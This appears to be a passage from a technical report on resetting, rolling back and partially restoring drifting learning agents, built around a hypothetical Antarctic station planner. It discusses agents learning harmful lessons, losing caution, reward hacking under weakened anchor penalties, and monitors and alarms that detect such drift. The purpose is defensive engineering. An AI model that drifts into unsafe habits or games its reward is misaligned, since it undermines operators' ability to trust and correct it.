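The best interval also depends on what the operators want to minimise. *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, gives numerical examples in which a server lost the fewest requests with a much shorter interval than the one that maximised its availability. It lost fewer still if it waited for an idle moment before restarting. The station could likewise wait for calm weather.

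A restart clears the errors that a fault has caused but leaves the fault in the program. In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues monitored Unix workstations at Duke University for 53 days. One failed on days 12, 30, 38 and 45, although it restarted after each failure.

Operators rarely know the failure curve in advance. Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* describes a way to estimate the best restart interval from observed failures without assuming a particular curve. A lone station would have only about seven failures in five years, so its operators would have to run many copies to failure before they left.

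### Resets and the drift models

A reset every T days limits a random walk to T days' worth of variance and a steady push to T days' worth of movement. The table applies a reset every 100 days to the earlier models, in which a shift of 1 or more is unacceptable. The last row is for a rare trait whose log-odds rise by 0.01 a night.

| Kind of drift | After 5 years, no resets | Just before each reset |
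|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Steady push | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Random steps, 1% pull | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Steady push, 1% pull | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Shift of 0.01 that grows 1% a day | Passes 1 by day 463 | 0.03 |
| Trait in 0.1% of responses | Over 99.9% of responses | 0.27% of responses |

Resets help most when drift speeds up over time, because they stop it while it is still slow. They add little when learning already moves the agent back toward its original behaviour.

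The rule about rising failure rates depends on someone noticing a failure and repairing it at once. Drift can go unnoticed for years, in which case resets can help even when the risk is constant. Suppose the planner has a one in 500 chance each night of learning a harmful lesson, like the one about refunds in the customer-service simulation. Without resets, it would spend about 73% of the five years under the influence of such a lesson. If a script cleared its memory every 100 days, the figure would be about 9%.

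For short intervals, the average cost per day is roughly

c/T + λT/2,

where λ is the daily chance of a harmful lesson and c is the cost of a reset, measured in days of drifted behaviour. The first term is the cost of the resets, and the second is the average share of time that the agent spends in a drifted state. The total is lowest at T = √(2c/λ). If losing its notes harms the station as much as ten days of drift would, the best interval is √(20/0.002) = 100 days.

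A reset does not remove a disposition the agent already had at deployment, so the CoinRun agents would still run to the right after one. Resets also achieve little if the surroundings soon recreate the drift. If the station's planner lost caution within 20 nights, much as agents did early in the memory experiments, clearing its memory every 100 days would give at most 20 better nights in each 100.

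### Context, memory or weights

The script has to choose which part of the agent to reset, and each choice has a different price.

| What the script resets | Drift it removes | Learning it costs | Drift that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Habits copied from recent actions | The current plan and unfinished work | Anything in the notes or weights |
| Memory | Faulty lessons and their descendants | What the agent knows about worn equipment | Changes in the weights |
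| Weights | Trained habits, dead units | Forecasts fitted to the present batteries | Lessons in the notes |
| All three | All of the above | Everything since deployment | Faults present at deployment, changes in the surroundings |

A context reset is cheap, but Tallam's test showed how much drift the notes can bring back.

Clearing the memory as well can have a large effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave agents memories that imitated the results of harmful evolution. When the agents answered the same questions without those memories, they behaved unsafely much less often.

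Resets erase useful warnings along with the bad lessons. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a safety-critical memory is gone, later versions of the agent have no record that the constraint existed. A deleted note returns only if something outside the agent restores it. Otherwise, if the planner learned in its first winter that a certain heater smokes at full power, it would have to learn this again after every reset. The operators could have the script save such warnings in a separate file, but the script would need a way to recognise them.

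### Resets in reinforcement learning

The first experiments on resetting learning agents examined performance rather than goals. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn too much from their earliest experience. In an extreme case, they collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot and updated the agent's network on them 100,000 times before normal training began. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

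A failing agent's experience is still useful. When the researchers gave its records to a new network, the network learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. They therefore kept an agent's records but periodically replaced some or all of its weights with random ones, rather than restoring weights from a tested state. Average scores, excluding the top and bottom quarters of results, rose by 26% on 26 Atari games and by 31% and 34% for two methods of controlling simulated robots. Agents that trained more times on each piece of data gained more. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) reports a similar result for resets of an agent's internal model of its surroundings, where agents that made more updates per step needed moderately more frequent resets.

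Performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. Deleting the records as well was very harmful. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network on the old records before it acts again, which a station could do while a simple fixed rule ran the heaters. But this training would bring back any habit that the records and the reward favour. If a flawed reward had led the old network to neglect the wind instrument, the new one would learn to neglect it from the same records.

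### Resets in language-model training

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's reward while damaging other abilities. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, tried to prevent this with two resets at once. Alongside the model's weights θ, they kept a running average θ̄, which they updated at every step:

θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ, with η = 0.99 or 0.995.

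At long intervals, they set the model to the average and then set the average to the original weights.

In a test, one model translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the first model could stop writing good English. The table shows quality scores for both translations, where higher is better.

| Training of the first model | German | English |
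|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a penalty for unusual English | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept most of the gain in German without any loss in English. In a larger test, LLaMA-7B learned to answer technical questions. Standard training reduced the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%, while training with resets left it at 11.0% and earned at least as much reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues used only two resets per run, chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and say that the method is sensitive to this choice.

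If a model's weights drift steadily in one direction, their running average follows about 1/(1 − η) updates behind, where η is the average's decay factor. With η at 0.99, resetting the model to the average therefore undoes only about 100 updates of drift. Random steps, however, mostly cancel out in the average. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) resets image networks to their running average when an alarm goes off, a method that relies on the drift having no persistent direction.

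In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) use "reset" to mean something close to the opposite of a rollback. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model. They found that in a long run this penalty can come to dominate and stop further improvement. When scores stalled or fell, they replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates, without returning the model itself to an earlier state. Training then became stable again.

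Resetting the anchor to the current model helps the model learn but weakens its tie to the original baseline. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that after i rounds of such training, the best policy is the same as under a single penalty 1/i as strong. A station that moved its anchor every three months would, in effect, have a twentieth of the original penalty after five years.

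Moving the anchor had mixed results in these experiments. On a summarising task, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose by 8 to 16 percentage points in three of four models and fell by half a point in the fourth. On a broader set of instructions, moving the anchor did slightly better than an ordinary penalty in one of three models and worse in the other two. A method that steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where the reward is more likely to be wrong, did best in all three.

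*ARMOR* (2026) tested a fixed anchor by resuming training from a copy of the model saved just before its performance began to fall, with a penalty for moving away from that copy. The penalty was not enough to make training both stable and productive. The usual penalty discourages outputs that the saved copy would rarely produce but does little to discourage a model from dropping outputs that the copy would produce. If the original station planner heated the wind instrument on half of all doubtful nights and the new one never did, the penalty would be only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the original never heated it and the new one sometimes did, the penalty would be infinite.

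### Partial resets

A script can also move the weights part of the way back:

θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ,

where θ₀ is the copy from deployment and λ is between 0 and 1. *RDumb++* (2026) compares these soft resets with full ones in image networks that adapt to new data without any labels. An alarm triggers both kinds. A version with full resets did especially well when the images changed sharply, and a version with soft resets was stable when they changed gradually.

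A soft reset every night with λ = 0.01 is the same as the 1% daily pull in the drift models, if the disposition moves in proportion to the weights. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024) presents a method for learning from the data how strongly to pull each weight. The method worked particularly well when the data changed slowly. It might suit the seasonal changes at the station, but a pull learned from forecasting errors would protect only what affects the forecasts.

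*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies networks that adapt without labels, which can collapse into giving the same few answers to every image. When the researchers delayed a reset past its normal point, accuracy fell below that of a method with no resets, because the weights had already become corrupted. The paper also argues that fixed schedules ignore the risk of collapse and that full resets destroy useful knowledge. Its method resets only part of the network, when the risk is high.

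### Repairing a memory

Notes are easier to repair selectively than weights, since a script can delete one note and keep the rest. But the agent may already have written other notes based on a faulty one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a button on a web page. Its memory contained the same wrong answer in three forms: a raw record, an observation drawn from it and a short summary. Some repair methods deleted all three notes, yet the agent still answered wrongly. Clearing the whole memory also failed, because the agent lost context it needed. The agent succeeded only when the repair program deleted the three notes, kept the harmless ones and replayed the steps that had depended on the bad notes, which produced correct replacements.

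This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the method. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the method improves recovery overall, but some errors come back.

How well selective repair works depends on how much each of the agent's notes covers. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers removed 1% of the turns from ten long conversations, along with the memories derived from them. This erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summarised a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns, which is about what chance would predict (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%). If the planner's notes each covered a few hours instead of a whole month, the station could remove one bad night without losing most of what it had learned.

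*ChronoMem* (2026) instead saves versions of the whole memory, as version control does for software, and can restore any of them. This works even if nobody knows which note caused the trouble, but it also discards every good note written since the restored version was saved. The script could try to bring those notes back one at a time. It would have to test more than whether each note helps with the work, because *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons that improve results contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly.

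### How far back to go

A rollback can preserve years of learning that a reset would erase, but the script has to find a copy from before the drift began. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues combined checkpoints to recover from failures with planned restarts to prevent them, but for ordinary programs. Choosing a checkpoint is harder for a drifting agent because there is no crash to show roughly when the problem began.

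In the monitoring example, the alarm took 33 days on average to detect a doubling of rule violations from 1% to 2% of tests. The delay varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 days, and exceeds 33 days in roughly four cases out of ten. In those cases, a copy from 33 days before the alarm would already have drifted. The script would have to go back about 60 days to be 95% sure of finding a copy that hadn't drifted, and about 80 days to be 99% sure.

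The alarm's running total is a better guide to which copy to restore than a fixed number of days. The usual estimate of when the change began is the last night the total was zero. The script could choose a copy from a few weeks earlier, in case the total fell back to zero by chance after the drift had begun.

Neither method works for slow drift. If violations rise steadily from 1% to 2% over a year, the alarm goes off around day 277. A copy from 80 days earlier breaks the rules in about 1.5% of tests, and only copies from the first weeks are close to the original 1%. The station should therefore keep some very old copies. Eleven copies, roughly 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 days old, plus the deployment copy, would cover almost any case without filling the disk.

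The script can also test a copy before using it. In 2,000 tests, a sound copy would break a rule about 20 times and a drifted one about 40 times, a difference that random variation would rarely hide. At 100 tests a night, this takes 20 nights, during which the station could run on the deployment copy with learning switched off. Testing several copies and choosing the one with the fewest violations is less reliable, because that copy may just have been lucky.

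### Bad copies and reset loops

A saved copy may have decayed on the disk, though error-correcting storage makes this unlikely. Even an intact copy can be useless if the rest of the system has changed. For example, if the planner rewrote its tools in the second year, first-year weights and notes may not work with them. The script should save the tools with each copy and start each copy in a simulator once a year to check that it still runs.

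A reset can also fail to fix the problem and so be repeated for years. The Spirit rover rebooted repeatedly in this way, though for a shorter time. Suppose a broken sensor recreates the drift 20 days after each reset and the alarm takes another 33 days to detect it. The station would reset itself about 34 times in five years and learn almost nothing between resets.

The script can recognise such a loop from the timing of the alarms. If false alarms average one every ten years, the chance of one within 60 days of a reset is about 1.6%. A second alarm that soon is strong evidence that the reset did not help. The script should then try something different, such as restoring an older copy. After a third alarm, it should run the deployment copy with learning switched off. It must keep its count of resets in a file that a reset does not erase. It should also rule out a faulty monitor, since a monitor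 that rejects everything would cause the same series of alarms.

### A restored agent in a changed world

Restoring an agent leaves its hardware and surroundings as they are. A rollback cannot recharge a drained battery or thaw an iced-up instrument. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* notes that the effects of an agent's past actions need separate handling, however its memory is repaired.

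The restored agent may also act on facts that are no longer true. Suppose a new battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours and the station needs 1.5 in reserve to keep its computer warm through a storm. The original controller stopped heating the wind instrument at 20% charge, which left 2 kilowatt-hours. After four years the battery holds 6, so 20% is 1.2 kilowatt-hours. If the controller is reset to its tested, approved state, it will again heat the instrument until the charge falls to 20%, and the computer could freeze in the next storm.

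An agent that has lost its memory may also repeat something it should do only once. If the station had two spare radio transmitters and the planner had already switched to the second, the restored planner might switch back to the first, which is broken.

A script could reduce the risks of a reset by measuring the battery's capacity, listing the broken equipment and putting the results in the agent's context each time. The script should use instrument readings wherever possible, because a summary by the drifted agent could pass on the drift. No such list covers every change since the copy was saved, so the risk still grows with the copy's age.

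### Restarting several copies in turn

A station with three controllers that vote on each decision can reset one while the other two keep working. In 2009, Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine, described a framework for this, which JPL developed for groups of servers that hold copies of the same data. A server that has just restarted cannot work at full capacity until it catches up with the others. It may also be more likely to fail during that time, because requests piled up while it was stopped. The framework restarts a server when it recognises a known warning sign, and also at random times in case there are warning signs nobody has foreseen. It performed well in tests with a mathematical model.

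For learning agents, staggered resets also make shared drift easier to detect. If one flawed reward pushes three controllers in the same direction and all three reset on the same day, they will always agree, so comparing them will not reveal the drift. If each resets every 99 days, 33 days after the one before, they will have drifted by different amounts. With a push of 0.001 a day, the most and least recently reset controllers will always differ by 0.066. This gap is small but always in the same direction, so a script could detect it by averaging over many tests.

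This works only if the restarted controller does not copy the others' learned behaviour while catching up. It needs their measurements, such as the battery's present capacity, but copying their notes and weights would also copy their drift. Until it has caught up, only two controllers can vote reliably, so a disagreement between them is a tie. The script should therefore postpone a planned reset if the reliability of either of the others is in doubt.

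### Matching the schedule to the drift

The best reset schedule depends on whether the drift builds up gradually, as it did through weights in the tests by Shao and colleagues, or arrives all at once, as it could through memory. Small, regular resets suit gradual drift. For sudden drift through memory, it is better to reset when a monitor detects a problem, because most regular resets would destroy good notes when nothing was wrong. Infrequent scheduled resets still make sense for removing bad lessons that the monitor misses.

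| Kind of change | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Leaks and rounding errors in the host software | Restart on a timer, in calm weather |
| Gradual drift in the weights | A slight nightly pull, or a soft reset every few months |
| Sudden collapse of the network | Full reset as soon as the alarm goes off |
| One harmful lesson | Delete it and whatever came from it, then replay |
| Harmful lessons that no test detects | Clear the memory at long intervals |
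| Drift that returns within weeks | Stop the learning that causes it |
| Fault present at deployment | No reset helps |
| Useful adaptation to worn equipment | Keep it, and copy the measurements into any restored agent |

For the Antarctic station, this would mean restarting the computer about every 100 days and moving the forecasting network's weights slightly towards those of a saved copy every night. That copy should come from retraining the network on recent measurements of the battery, because a pull towards the original weights would make the forecasts fit the battery as it used to be. The planner's weights would stay frozen, and its memory would go back to an older version only after an alarm or at the end of each winter, when a few weeks of poor decisions would do the least harm.
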